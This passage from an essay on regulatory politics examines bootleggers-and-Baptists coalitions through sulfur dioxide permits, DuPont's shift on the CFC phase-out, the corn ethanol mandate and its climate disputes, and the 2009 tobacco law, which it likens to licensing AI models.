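During the 1980s, growing concern about acid rain strengthened the case for cutting sulfur dioxide, while the case for requiring a scrubber at every new plant weakened as the harm from the old plants became clear. The 1990 law therefore shows that a particular method can be dropped while the goal survives, provided the Baptists get something they value more in exchange. It doesn't show what a coalition does when the harm turns out to be smaller than people thought.

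Environmental groups got a firm national limit that covered old plants. EDF, which had fought the coal industry over the ceiling in 1979, helped the White House develop the permit plan. Zywicki (2002) argues in *Baptists?* that environmental groups behave like any other self-interested lobby, and cites their resistance to cheaper methods as evidence. The Sierra Club's defense of high-sulfur coal fits his argument, but EDF's support for tradable permits counts against it.

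Utilities had little reason to defend the old rule. A utility that had already built a scrubber could keep using it and sell the permits it no longer needed, so its investment kept its value. But high-sulfur mines couldn't move to Wyoming's low-sulfur coal. Their defenders won extra permits for some utilities that installed scrubbers, but Byrd's proposal to compensate miners who lost their jobs failed in the Senate by one vote. The miners' union was still trying to protect its members' jobs 11 years later. Its president, Cecil E. Roberts, told a Senate committee that the union would support further sulfur cuts designed to preserve those jobs, but not cuts that pushed utilities away from coal (*Testimony of Cecil E. Roberts*, 2001).

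The people whose livelihoods depended on the rule fought hard, roughly as one would expect from Tullock's argument, and they lost once their former allies had a better offer.

The coal producers' gain depended on a percentage clause that Congress could remove while still cutting sulfur. It would be much harder to remove the timber companies' gain from the logging restrictions that protected the northern spotted owl without also losing the protection. Those restrictions made timber owned by companies such as Weyerhaeuser more valuable by leaving public trees standing, which was also what the owl's defenders wanted.

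## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

In the dispute over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), unlike the one over scrubbers, new evidence strengthened the case for the rule campaigners wanted. DuPont, the American company that made the most CFCs, opposed limits for over a decade and then supported them.

CFCs are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. General Motors' laboratories discovered them in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them as Freon. They were cheap and nontoxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators and spray cans, to clean electronics and to make plastic foam. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's study of the company's strategy, *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

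In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone to ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

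DuPont and other producers paid for research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Its customers acted sooner, starting with Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, which announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its sprays. Other brands followed, and federal agencies then phased out most aerosol uses. European governments rejected that approach. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market because of the aerosol ban and were left with so much spare capacity that real prices stayed flat for more than a decade.

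When the EPA proposed wider restrictions in 1980, DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and industrial users. The case for the rule weakened for a few years after the National Academy of Sciences predicted an ozone loss of 2 to 4 percent in its 1982 and 1983 reports, down from earlier estimates of 10 to 15 percent. The EPA's proposal stalled, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. The aerosol ban stayed in force, although it had cost CFC producers money. Spray makers had already switched away from CFCs, so few companies had much to gain from repeal.

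### DuPont changes sides

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Models had predicted a slow decline in ozone, and researchers disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process caused the hole. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried.

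That September DuPont came out in favor of international limits. It maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but accepted that emissions three to five times as high would do serious damage. It was arguing for a freeze, and still thought the science did not justify immediate cuts. A year later, in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments went further and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

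The evidence grew stronger almost immediately. Research aircraft over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, which linked the ozone hole to chlorine. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Modelers had not expected a loss that large until much later.

On March 4, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. He wrote that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions, in a letter partly reprinted in *Du Pont*, Greenpeace's attack on the company. Three weeks later, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont announced that it would end production as substitutes became available. It set no date. Company officials thought alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away, the Los Angeles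 Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

### Profit, American rules and science

Maxwell and Briscoe treat DuPont's commercial interests as a major factor in the phase-out. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity. DuPont had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but they were more expensive to make, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were on sale, so only governments could create a market for them.

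The company expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the most common CFCs. It hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain chlorine but destroy much less ozone. At those prices, 40 percent of the volume would bring in two to four times the old revenue, though production costs would also rise. Refrigerator makers had little reason to object, because the refrigerant was a tiny part of a refrigerator's cost. The chemistry was difficult enough to keep small producers out, at least for a while.

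A shortage could also make the old product more profitable. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes Michael Parr, a manager in DuPont's chemicals business, as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

If DuPont turned against CFCs for profit, patents and know-how on the substitutes are a more plausible motive than the popular explanation, which is that its CFC patents had run out. Any patent on the original compounds, which date from the 1920s, would have expired decades before 1986, so expiry can't explain why the company changed its policy that year. Company officials also denied the patent-expiry explanation to researchers, but this is weaker evidence than the dates because a denial was to be expected.

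Even so, the prospect of selling substitutes doesn't explain the timing. DuPont already knew about substitutes in 1980, when it was organizing resistance to the EPA. By 1986 it faced a stronger threat of regulation at home. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act on its own 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous, and won a settlement that required a decision. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* credits the lawsuit with leverage at home and abroad, because a limit only in the United States would have put American firms at a disadvantage.

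NRDC has an obvious reason to tell the story this way, but Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, describe the same fear in the industry. Steed and the Alliance's director both thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless producers acted. They had learned from the aerosol ban what American rules would cost without matching European ones. DuPont was therefore more concerned with making its rivals bear the same costs than with raising their costs above its own.

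European producers had the same long-term interest in expensive substitutes as DuPont, but they still had their aerosol market and were under less pressure at home. They suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, and they would accept only limits that left room for growth. This suggests that the profit motive was not enough without a threat of regulation. Lawsuits from people with skin cancer might also have worried an American company, but Maxwell and Briscoe's account doesn't mention them.

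DuPont said it had followed the science. Heckert recalled that once hard evidence appeared, "we didn't hesitate to act", and another executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. The executive's claim is hard to believe, since managers had spent two years working out what a phase-out would mean for the business. But the timing supports part of the company's account. The Ozone Trends Panel's report came out in March 1988, and DuPont's substitutes, patents and competitors did not change that month.

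Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont officials expected the report to bring faster regulation, and that the vice-president for external affairs wanted the company to announce first and take the credit. Either way, the evidence prompted the decision, by convincing DuPont's managers directly or by convincing them that regulators would act.

Diplomats gave themselves more of the credit. Mustafa Tolba, who headed the United Nations Environment Programme, hailed a new era of "environmental statesmanship". Negotiators solved problems that DuPont's self-interest would not have solved. American officials had to assure the company that the treaty would give Europeans no advantage, and in 1990 industrial countries agreed to a fund to help poorer countries switch. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, science and economic incentives were all necessary. A single case can't establish that,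 but the three together fit this case better than any one of them alone.

### Taxing away the rent

DuPont gained less than it had planned because Congress taxed CFCs to capture some of the extra income that producers would earn from the shortage. In a hypothetical example, a producer sells 100 million kilograms a year at $1.00 per kilogram. Each kilogram costs 90 cents to make, so the producer earns $10 million. If a cap halves its output and the price rises to $2.50, it earns $80 million. A tax of $1.40 per kilogram brings its profit back to $10 million, and the government collects the other $70 million. Buyers still pay $2.50 because the cap determines how much they can buy, and the ozone layer gets the same protection.

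Congress also limited HCFCs in 1990, over DuPont's objection that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in them. Meanwhile, electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for a new solvent, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

DuPont continued to support the phase-out despite these setbacks. In 1991, after United Nations scientists found that ozone loss was advancing faster than expected, the company moved its own end date for CFCs up to 1996, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported. By then it had committed to the substitutes and was urging the EPA to speed up.

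### A treaty that governments can revise

The Montreal Protocol set limits, with dates, on each country's production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. It requires governments to review those limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. The panel on atmospheric science alerts governments to new problems as they arise, according to the World Meteorological Organization's notice *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026).

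Governments can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list without a new treaty. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The adjustment binds every member after six months without ratification, even those that voted against it. Adding a chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

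| Year | Evidence at the time | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Antarctic ozone hole, with its cause in dispute | CFC production to fall by half |
| 1990 | Chlorine tied to the hole; losses over the Northern Hemisphere | CFC production to end by 2000 |
| 1992 | Ozone loss faster than expected | Industrial countries to end CFC production by 1996; first limits on HCFCs |
| 2016 | Replacement chemicals adding to global warming | Production of those replacements to fall by 80 to 85 percent |

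Trade measures discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty. Members may not trade the listed chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join risked losing its supply, and a producer could not escape the limits by moving to such a country. Every country has since joined.

The treaty also has exemptions. Developing countries had extra time to comply, and governments could approve continued production for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Unlike the exemption for old American power plants, these either ended on a set date or needed fresh approval. Production of the chemicals as feedstock, or raw material for other products, is exempt from the limits with no end date.

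A company that expected to profit helped bring about a well-founded rule, and each major revision under the treaty's review procedure made the rule stricter as the evidence grew. But governments have never had to decide whether to relax the main limits in response to evidence that the danger was small, so the treaty's record can't show whether they would.

### Replacing the replacements

HCFCs were a temporary substitute, and the treaty's members later agreed to phase them out too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced them in many uses. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016, HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year.

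In October 2016, governments meeting in Rwanda adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the treaty. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) explains that this was legally difficult because the treaty existed to protect the ozone layer, which HFCs did not harm. Governments relied on a duty in the parent convention to prevent harm from changes in climate that affect the ozone layer. Most industrial countries must cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries must cut them by 80 percent by 2045, and a smaller group must cut them by 85 percent by 2047.

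By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. The secretariat projects that the cuts will prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

DuPont also backed this phase-out, and Chemours, the company it spun off in 2015, again had a newer product to sell. Chemours had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in refrigerants called HFOs, and its chief executive met the head of the EPA in May 2017 to discuss them. The Intercept (2018), using records the Sierra Club obtained, reported that the company wanted the agency to help it promote HFOs and hold off more environmentally friendly options.

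### Recovery and its limits

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 United Nations assessment projected ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

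The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records, which NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes to unusual weather. A scientist tracking the hole estimated that it would have been at least a million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine compounds had still been at their 2000 peak.

The feedstock exemption is a more lasting problem. Scientists had assumed that about 0.5 percent of feedstock production leaked into the air, but newer estimates are closer to 3.6 percent. MIT reported that its scientists and others project that the ozone layer will recover in about 2073 instead of 2066 if leaks continue at that rate.

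Nitrous oxide also depletes ozone, but a proposal to bring it under the Montreal Protocol failed for lack of consensus at a meeting in July 2026, according to the trade publication Refindustry. Most human emissions of it come from farming, where no dominant producer has a substitute ready to sell, as DuPont did for CFCs.

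## The ethanol mandate after environmental groups turned against it

Unlike the ozone treaty's members, Congress has had to decide what to do with a law whose justification had weakened. The law requires the use of ethanol, an alcohol that American distillers make mostly from corn and that fuel companies mix into gasoline. Some environmental groups once promoted ethanol as a way to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Several of the largest now want Congress to scale back the law, but in 2026 the government raised the total biofuel requirement to a record.

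### Earth Day 1998

Yandle described an early part of this story in his 1999 article. Gasoline blended with ethanol received a federal tax break of 5.4 cents a gallon, which members of Congress from oil-producing areas were trying to end. A typical blend was one-tenth ethanol, so the break was worth 54 cents per gallon of ethanol.

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gas emissions, was then in the news. The National Corn Growers Association and the Renewable Fuels Association, which represents ethanol producers, used Earth Day 1998 to publicize ethanol's benefits for the climate. Agriculture Secretary Dan Glickman and Mary Nichols, the EPA's head of air policy, also made the climate argument, and the subsidy survived.

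Yandle describes the growers as bootleggers in "Baptist costumes", which makes this a covert coalition. He credits the climate argument with saving the subsidy, but that is hard to check because Congress had already supported ethanol for two decades, and farm-state members would have defended the tax break anyway.

### What refiners have to do

In 2005, Congress went from encouraging renewable fuel to requiring it by creating the Renewable Fuel Standard. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026) explains that the program began by requiring 4 billion gallons in 2006. A 2007 law expanded the program and set a target of 36 billion gallons for 2022.

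The 2007 law reserved a growing part of the total for "advanced" biofuels, such as biodiesel and cellulosic fuel, which is made from grass, wood or crop waste. Refiners can fill the rest with conventional biofuel, which in practice means corn ethanol. This remainder, which reached 15 billion gallons in 2015, is the total requirement minus the advanced requirement, rather than a separate quota. For 2022, EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) lists requirements of 20.63 billion gallons in total and 5.63 billion of advanced fuel, which left 15 billion for conventional biofuel.

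The EPA turns the national volume into a percentage of the gasoline and diesel that each refiner or importer sells. Refiners and importers comply by using credits called Renewable Identification Numbers (RINs). Yacobucci (2018), in *Background on Renewable Identification Numbers under the Renewable Fuel Standard*, told Congress that each gallon of renewable fuel generally creates one RIN, and that companies can buy and sell RINs like other commodities.

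If the standard is 10 percent, a refiner that sells a billion gallons owes the EPA 100 million credits. If it has blended only 60 million gallons of ethanol, it must buy the other 40 million credits from companies that blended more than required.

The price of a credit roughly equals the gap between what ethanol costs to make and what fuel companies would willingly pay for the required quantity. If ethanol costs $2.00 a gallon to make and they would pay only $1.60, they will buy it only if they can sell its credit for 40 cents. If oil becomes expensive and they would pay $2.10 anyway, the credit is worth almost nothing and the mandate changes little. That was roughly the situation in 2007, when corn ethanol output was 1.8 billion gallons above the requirement, according to the Environmental Working Group's *The Unintended Environmental Impacts of the Renewable Fuels Standard*.

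The 2007 law also set environmental conditions. Conventional biofuel had to produce at least 20 percent less greenhouse gas than gasoline over its life cycle, and crops had to come from land that farmers were cultivating before December 19, 2007.

Both conditions were weaker than they looked. In 2009 the EPA's administrator said that corn distilleries already finished or under construction would probably be exempt from the emissions test (*Climate Change Abatement Strategies*). *The Carbon Footprint of Biofuels* (Holzman 2008) counted 114 plants in mid-2007, with a capacity of 5.6 billion gallons, and another 80 under construction that would double it. If all of them qualified, about 11 of the 15 billion gallons would be exempt. The EPA also chose to monitor the country's total farmland instead of tracing corn to particular fields.

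### The coalition behind the mandate

Corn growers and ethanol producers were the obvious bootleggers. The most prominent Baptist was NRDC, whose lawsuit had pushed the EPA to act on CFCs. *Growing Energy* (Greene, Celik et al., 2004) set out NRDC's case that biofuels could help end American dependence on oil. Its authors came from two advocacy groups, NRDC and the Union of Concerned Scientists, and from several universities. BIO (2004), the biotechnology industry's trade body, praised the report the day it came out and asked for federal money to build refineries.

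People worried about imported oil had their own reason to join the coalition. Hayes, Ballentine and Mazurek (2007), in *The Promise of Biofuels*, called biofuels "a potential policy twofer" because they seemed to address both oil dependence and car emissions.

Environmental support was never as broad as later accounts suggest. In 2016 the Bloomberg reporter Jennifer Dlouhy wrote that conservationists had helped persuade Congress to require ethanol. But according to Roll Call's *Enviros Take on Ethanol* (2008), most environmental groups opposed the larger mandate in the 2007 energy bill, but stayed neutral on the bill or supported it because it also raised fuel economy standards for cars. NRDC was the exception. Its post from that summer, *Getting the House to Get Biofuels Right*, links to cautionary papers by three other groups, though it adds that all three thought biofuels could help if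 produced the right way.

NRDC supplied much of the environmental argument for the expanded mandate, while the other environmental groups were at best reluctant partners. Any group that never supported the mandate can't be counted as a Baptist that later abandoned it.

### Counting the plowed land

The scientific case for corn ethanol weakened about ten weeks after the 2007 law formally took effect. Burning ethanol releases carbon dioxide, as burning gasoline does, but analysts gave ethanol a credit for the carbon dioxide that corn absorbs as it grows. On the usual figures, corn ethanol emitted 74 grams of greenhouse gas per megajoule of energy, 20 percent less than gasoline's 92 grams.

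Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* that earlier estimates of ethanol's emissions counted the benefit of using land for fuel but not the effects of taking it away from other uses. If American corn is used for fuel, grain prices rise, and farmers around the world plow forest and grassland to replace the missing food, which releases carbon stored in the plants and soil.

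Their estimate came from a model of world agriculture:

- An extra 56 billion liters of ethanol (about 15 billion gallons) would divert corn from 12.8 million hectares of American cropland.
- Farmers worldwide would bring 10.8 million hectares of new land into cultivation. The figure is smaller because a by-product of distilling replaces some animal feed and higher prices reduce demand for food.
- Each converted hectare would release an average of 351 metric tons of greenhouse gas, or about 3.8 billion tons in all.
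- Spread over 30 years of ethanol production, that adds 104 grams per megajoule.

Counting land-use emissions raises ethanol's total to 177 grams per megajoule, nearly double gasoline's. Without them, replacing gasoline with ethanol saves only about 18.5 grams per megajoule, so offsetting 30 years of land-use emissions at 104 grams per megajoule takes about 170 years. The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 167.

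The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about crop yields and about which land farmers would plow. When Searchinger and colleagues assumed better yields, cleaner distilleries and half the emissions per hectare, the payback period fell from 167 years to 34, which is still longer than the 30 years they considered relevant.

The EPA included land use in its own analysis in 2010. It projected that by 2022 corn ethanol would emit 21 percent less than gasoline, just enough to meet the 20 percent threshold.

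### The 2022 estimate and its critics

In *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) used records of what American farmers did to estimate the effects of the 2007 expansion. They estimated that it raised annual ethanol production by 5.5 billion gallons and corn prices by about 31 percent, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 70 percent for prices. Higher prices led farmers to keep 2.1 million more hectares in crops. Fertilizer use also rose, which increased the nitrate washing out of farmland by about 5 percent.

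Carbon from the additional cropland came to 29.7 grams per megajoule of ethanol, and nitrous oxide from fertilizer added another 9. Lark and colleagues replaced the figures for American land in three existing calculations of ethanol's emissions with this total of 38.7 grams. They concluded that ethanol's carbon intensity was "no less than gasoline and likely at least 24% higher", which Inside Climate News quoted in *Corn-Based Ethanol May Be Worse For the Climate Than Gasoline*.

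The Department of Agriculture disputed the Lark estimate. Its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022) focuses on land leaving the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to keep fields out of production, usually for 10 to 15 years. The estimate implies a loss of about 73 metric tons of greenhouse gas per acre. A field would have to absorb nearly 5 tons a year to store that much in 15 years, but the department's own model uses about 0.4. The department says Lark and colleagues treated these fields as old grassland. It also objects that they used a formula based partly on Canadian measurements from 1945 and 1982, and left out shifts between different kinds of cropland.

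The memo draws on a critique by Taheripour and colleagues, who also argued that the study counted some nitrous oxide twice. Argonne National Laboratory, which developed a widely used model of fuel emissions, posted the critique on its website.

Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Taheripour et al*, rejected the double-counting charge, saying the EPA's figures list ordinary fertilizer emissions separately from those caused by land-use change. They noted that 36 percent of reserve land had stayed in the program for at least two contracts, and that the disputed formula included many once-farmed grasslands. They also criticized Argonne's model, in which plowing land that alternates between crops and pasture adds carbon to the soil, contrary to nearly all field measurements.

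The soil dispute matters less than it seems to. Suppose the department is right and the carbon loss is only a tenth of Lark's figure, while the nitrous oxide figure stands:

| Method of counting emissions | Original result, compared with gasoline | With Lark's estimate | With nine-tenths less carbon from land |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2010 | 21% lower | 24% higher | 4% lower |
| California's fuel program | 24% lower | 12% higher | 16% lower |
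| Argonne | 42% lower | 3% lower | 32% lower |

The choice of method changes the estimate of ethanol's emissions about as much as the soil carbon figure does. The "24% higher" result comes from one of three methods, and Lark and colleagues call for a full reanalysis instead of substituting new land-use estimates into existing ones. But with the EPA's method, ethanol misses the target of cutting emissions 20 percent relative to gasoline, even if the study's critics are mostly right about soil.

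Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The department exists partly to help farmers, and the National Wildlife Federation, which campaigns against the mandate, helped pay for the Lark study, according to The Western Producer's *U.S. corn-based ethanol worse for the climate than gasoline, study finds*. Corn ethanol was once accepted as having a modest climate benefit. That benefit now seems uncertain, though not disproved, and few legislators would introduce a 15-billion-gallon mandate today because of it.

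### Who changed sides, and when

Friends of the Earth, the Clean Air Task Force and the Environmental Working Group were the first to act against the mandate. In spring 2008 they and the Earth Policy Institute asked a House committee to reconsider it, and they later asked the Senate to suspend it, according to Friends of the Earth's *Groups to EPW* (2008). They also urged the EPA to grant a temporary waiver that the governor of Texas had requested. The agency refused in August, a decision Friends of the Earth criticized in *EPA Ignores Warnings Over Flawed Ethanol Mandate* (2008).

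The environmental groups' new allies included oil refiners, who had to buy the ethanol, and livestock producers, who were competing with distilleries for corn. The Grocery Manufacturers Association helped organize their campaign. This was a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition for weakening a rule, and it lost despite having both a moral argument and money.

NRDC took longer, and in May 2008 it was still defending the mandate's environmental safeguards. By October 2010 the ethanol lobby was accusing it of deserting existing biofuels. The Renewable Fuels Association's *Hypocrisy in the Name of the Planet* (2010) made that accusation and claimed that such groups need constant conflict to raise money. By 2016, Dlouhy reported, NRDC was warning that most corn ethanol "carries grave risks to the climate, wildlife, waterways and food security".

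In 2016, the president of the National Wildlife Federation told a House committee that the mandate, though created with good intentions, had destroyed prairie and damaged water supplies. The following year the federation, the Sierra Club and Mighty Earth asked Congress to lower the requirements for fuels made from food crops. The National Wildlife Federation's *Backlash Grows in Wake of Record Gulf of Mexico Dead Zone* quotes former congressman Henry Waxman calling most biofuels "a cure worse than the disease".

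Few of these groups wanted to abolish the program. A Mighty Earth campaigner told The Washington Times (2018) that many Democrats had expected corn ethanol to be a bridge to more advanced biofuels, but that this "clearly hasn't happened". NRDC and the others still wanted support for those advanced fuels, so they had a reason to ask for changes rather than repeal. In 2016 Jeremy Martin, the Union of Concerned Scientists' fuel expert, defended the mandate, arguing that it was a scapegoat for growth in ethanol use that would probably have happened without it.

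### The tax credit Congress let go

Ethanol's tax break fared worse than the mandate. Congress cut it from 51 to 45 cents a gallon in 2008 and let it expire at the end of 2011. American distilleries produced about 13.9 billion gallons that year, so the credit cost the Treasury roughly $6 billion.

Environmental groups opposed both the mandate and the tax credit, so their opposition can't explain why only the credit ended. A better explanation is that the credit had a sunset clause, so its defenders had to win a vote each time it came up for renewal, while the mandate's opponents had to win a vote to repeal it. The credit also appeared in the federal budget at a time of large deficits, while the mandate's cost was spread across the price of fuel.

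The ethanol industry also needed the tax credit less once the mandate required fuel companies to buy much more ethanol than they would have chosen to. In the earlier example, ethanol costs $2.00 to make and is worth $1.60 to fuel companies. A 45-cent tax credit closes the 40-cent gap, and the RIN price falls to almost nothing. If Congress ends the credit, the RIN price rises to 40 cents, and distillers sell the same quantity for about the same price, but drivers pay for the gap instead of taxpayers.

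While Congress was considering another extension, NRDC's *Coalition calls on President Obama to follow the science* cited industry insiders who admitted that the credit was unnecessary. Production reached 15.8 billion gallons in 2019 without the credit, which supports their claim. The bootleggers gave up the credit, which was easier to attack, and kept the mandate, which mattered more, much as Indiana's liquor stores did with Sunday sales and cold beer.

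### How the mandate kept going

The mandate's strongest defenders were members of Congress from corn-growing states. When 24 lawmakers asked the EPA in 2008 to halve the next year's 9-billion-gallon ethanol requirement, Senator John Thune of South Dakota promised a letter opposing any cut. The issue split Republicans by region, and Democrats who wanted reform risked offending colleagues who reliably supported other environmental measures. In 2016 an analyst thought the House might have enough votes for an overhaul, but a bill to cap ethanol at 9.7 percent of gasoline demand did not pass Congress.

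Investment made the mandate harder to remove, as Coate and Morris's model predicts. By the time Searchinger's paper appeared, companies had built or started nearly 200 distilleries, and refiners were adopting a 10 percent ethanol blend as standard gasoline. Lark and colleagues accept that lowering the mandate might not reduce ethanol use much, because the plants are already built and the fuel has a market. This weakens both the environmental case for repeal and the industry's case for keeping the mandate.

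Supporters also defended the mandate on grounds of energy security, which had been part of the case from the beginning. The 2007 law was called the Energy Independence and Security Act. By 2020 the United States exported more petroleum than it imported, but officials continued to make the argument. In its 2026 rule, EPA cited energy security and strengthening rural communities. It put a dollar value on the rule's costs and energy security benefits, but not on its effect on the climate.

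Congress set the mandate's total volumes only through 2022, and the EPA has chosen them since. The EPA must consider climate, water, wildlife, energy security, fuel costs, jobs and food prices, but the law doesn't say how much weight each should have. The EPA therefore doesn't have to cut volumes in response to evidence of environmental harm. It has reduced volumes when there was too little fuel to meet them, particularly cellulosic fuel. Lark and colleagues found that it had never revised volumes because of environmental performance.

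The mandate's survival is a problem for Yandle's claim that "it takes both". Counting farm incomes and energy security as Baptist arguments could save the claim, since politicians make them in the public interest. But almost any industry can claim to support jobs or national strength, so the claim would then rule out very little. A simpler explanation is that the coalition lost part of its moral support, and its remaining members and friendly officials were strong enough to carry on.

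The ethanol case is less informative about rules that restrict what firms may make. The Renewable Fuel Standard requires companies to buy a product, so it led an industry to build plants and gave thousands of farmers a reason to defend the mandate. A limit on production may lead to much less investment of that kind. It can still create valuable privileges, like Tullock's permits, but they may belong to a few firms backed by fewer voters.

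### Record volumes in 2026

In March 2026 the EPA set total renewable fuel requirements of 26.81 billion gallons for 2026 and 27.02 billion for 2027 (Neeley, *RFS Final Rule*, 2026). The conventional level stays at 15 billion gallons in both years, before adjustments for exempt refineries. *US EPA finalizes renewable fuels volumes for 2026-2027* (DieselNet, 2026) reports that the agency kept it there to give corn growers and ethanol producers continued certainty.

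The EPA expects the supply of conventional biofuel to fall short of 15 billion gallons. Refiners will have to make up the difference with advanced fuels, chiefly diesel made from soybean oil and other fats. Soybean growers therefore benefit from a target originally meant for corn ethanol.

Refiners have had some success in the fight over exemptions. The EPA can excuse small refineries from the mandate, and it ruled on 175 petitions in August 2025. If it doesn't reassign the excused gallons to other refiners, demand for biofuel falls. The 2026 rule reassigned 70 percent of the volumes excused for 2023 to 2025. Law360's *EPA Grants 29 Small Refiners Renewable Fuel Exemptions* reported that the agency later excused 29 more refiners from nearly 1.8 billion gallons. In October its administrator, Lee Zeldin, visited an Iowa ethanol plant with the head of the Renewable Fuels Association and proposed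 reassigning all of those gallons, according to AgWired's *EPA Proposes Full SRE Volume Reallocation* (2026).

Opposition continues, and the Washington Examiner's *Conservatives press House to overturn EPA ethanol-blending quotas* describes one attempt to overturn the quotas. Public opinion seems to favor the mandate. Zimmerman's *Poll Shows Record Support for RFS* (2026) reported that 74 percent of registered voters supported it, though the Renewable Fuels Association released the poll.

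The EPA also plans to reduce the credits for fuel that is imported or made from imported ingredients, starting in 2028 or soon after. Its original proposal would have halved them. The agency argues that such fuel does nothing for energy independence. The change would also raise costs for American producers' foreign rivals. Imported ingredients include used cooking oil, and Searchinger and colleagues had recommended using waste products of this kind because they need no new cropland.

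## Tobacco control, Philip Morris and e-cigarettes

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Obama signed on June 22, 2009, forbids companies to sell a new tobacco product until the government approves it. This makes it the historical case closest in form to licensing AI models. Congress wrote the law with cigarettes in mind, but its strictest provision has mainly affected e-cigarettes, which heat a liquid containing nicotine instead of burning tobacco.

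The Act put the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in charge of cigarettes, smokeless tobacco and loose tobacco for hand-rolling. It restricted advertising, required more explicit warnings, and banned every cigarette flavor except menthol. It also let the agency set standards for what goes into cigarettes, but only Congress can ban cigarettes or require the removal of all their nicotine.

A company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must first show that allowing it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". According to FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities*, a report to Congress for fiscal 2025, the agency must consider the effect on the whole population, including whether smokers would become more likely to quit and whether people who use no tobacco would become more likely to start. The law gives the agency 180 days to decide.

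A product is "new" if it was not on the American market on February 15, 2007, or if its maker has changed it since. Cigarettes already on sale that day could stay on sale without passing the test. A later cigarette can also avoid the test if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. A less harmful product that resembles nothing sold in 2007 has to go through the full review.

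### What Philip Morris wanted

The big cigarette companies already knew that a public health agreement could protect them from competition. In 1998 the four largest, which had about 99 percent of sales, agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and E-Cigs* (Adler, Meiners and colleagues, 2015), which Yandle co-wrote, explains that the deal discouraged price cuts because it divided the payments by current market share, so a company that won customers also owed more. The states then passed laws that made companies outside the agreement pay at least as much, so newcomers couldn't undercut the four.

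Philip Morris, the market leader, had meanwhile fought the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco all the way to the Supreme Court. In February 2000, weeks before the Court ruled for the companies, Philip Morris decided to seek FDA regulation instead. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009) describes its lobbying, which is unusually well documented. Company representatives met congressional staff and helped write bills. They publicly criticized two early bills while privately rallying support for them, so that the company would not seem to be dictating terms. When a 2000 draft left out a protection against damages in state lawsuits, the company's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

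Philip Morris said it wanted "sensible regulation" that respected adults' right to smoke and guided companies toward less risky products. It also said a law would remove uncertainty. Researchers Barker cites thought the company also hoped to repair its public image.

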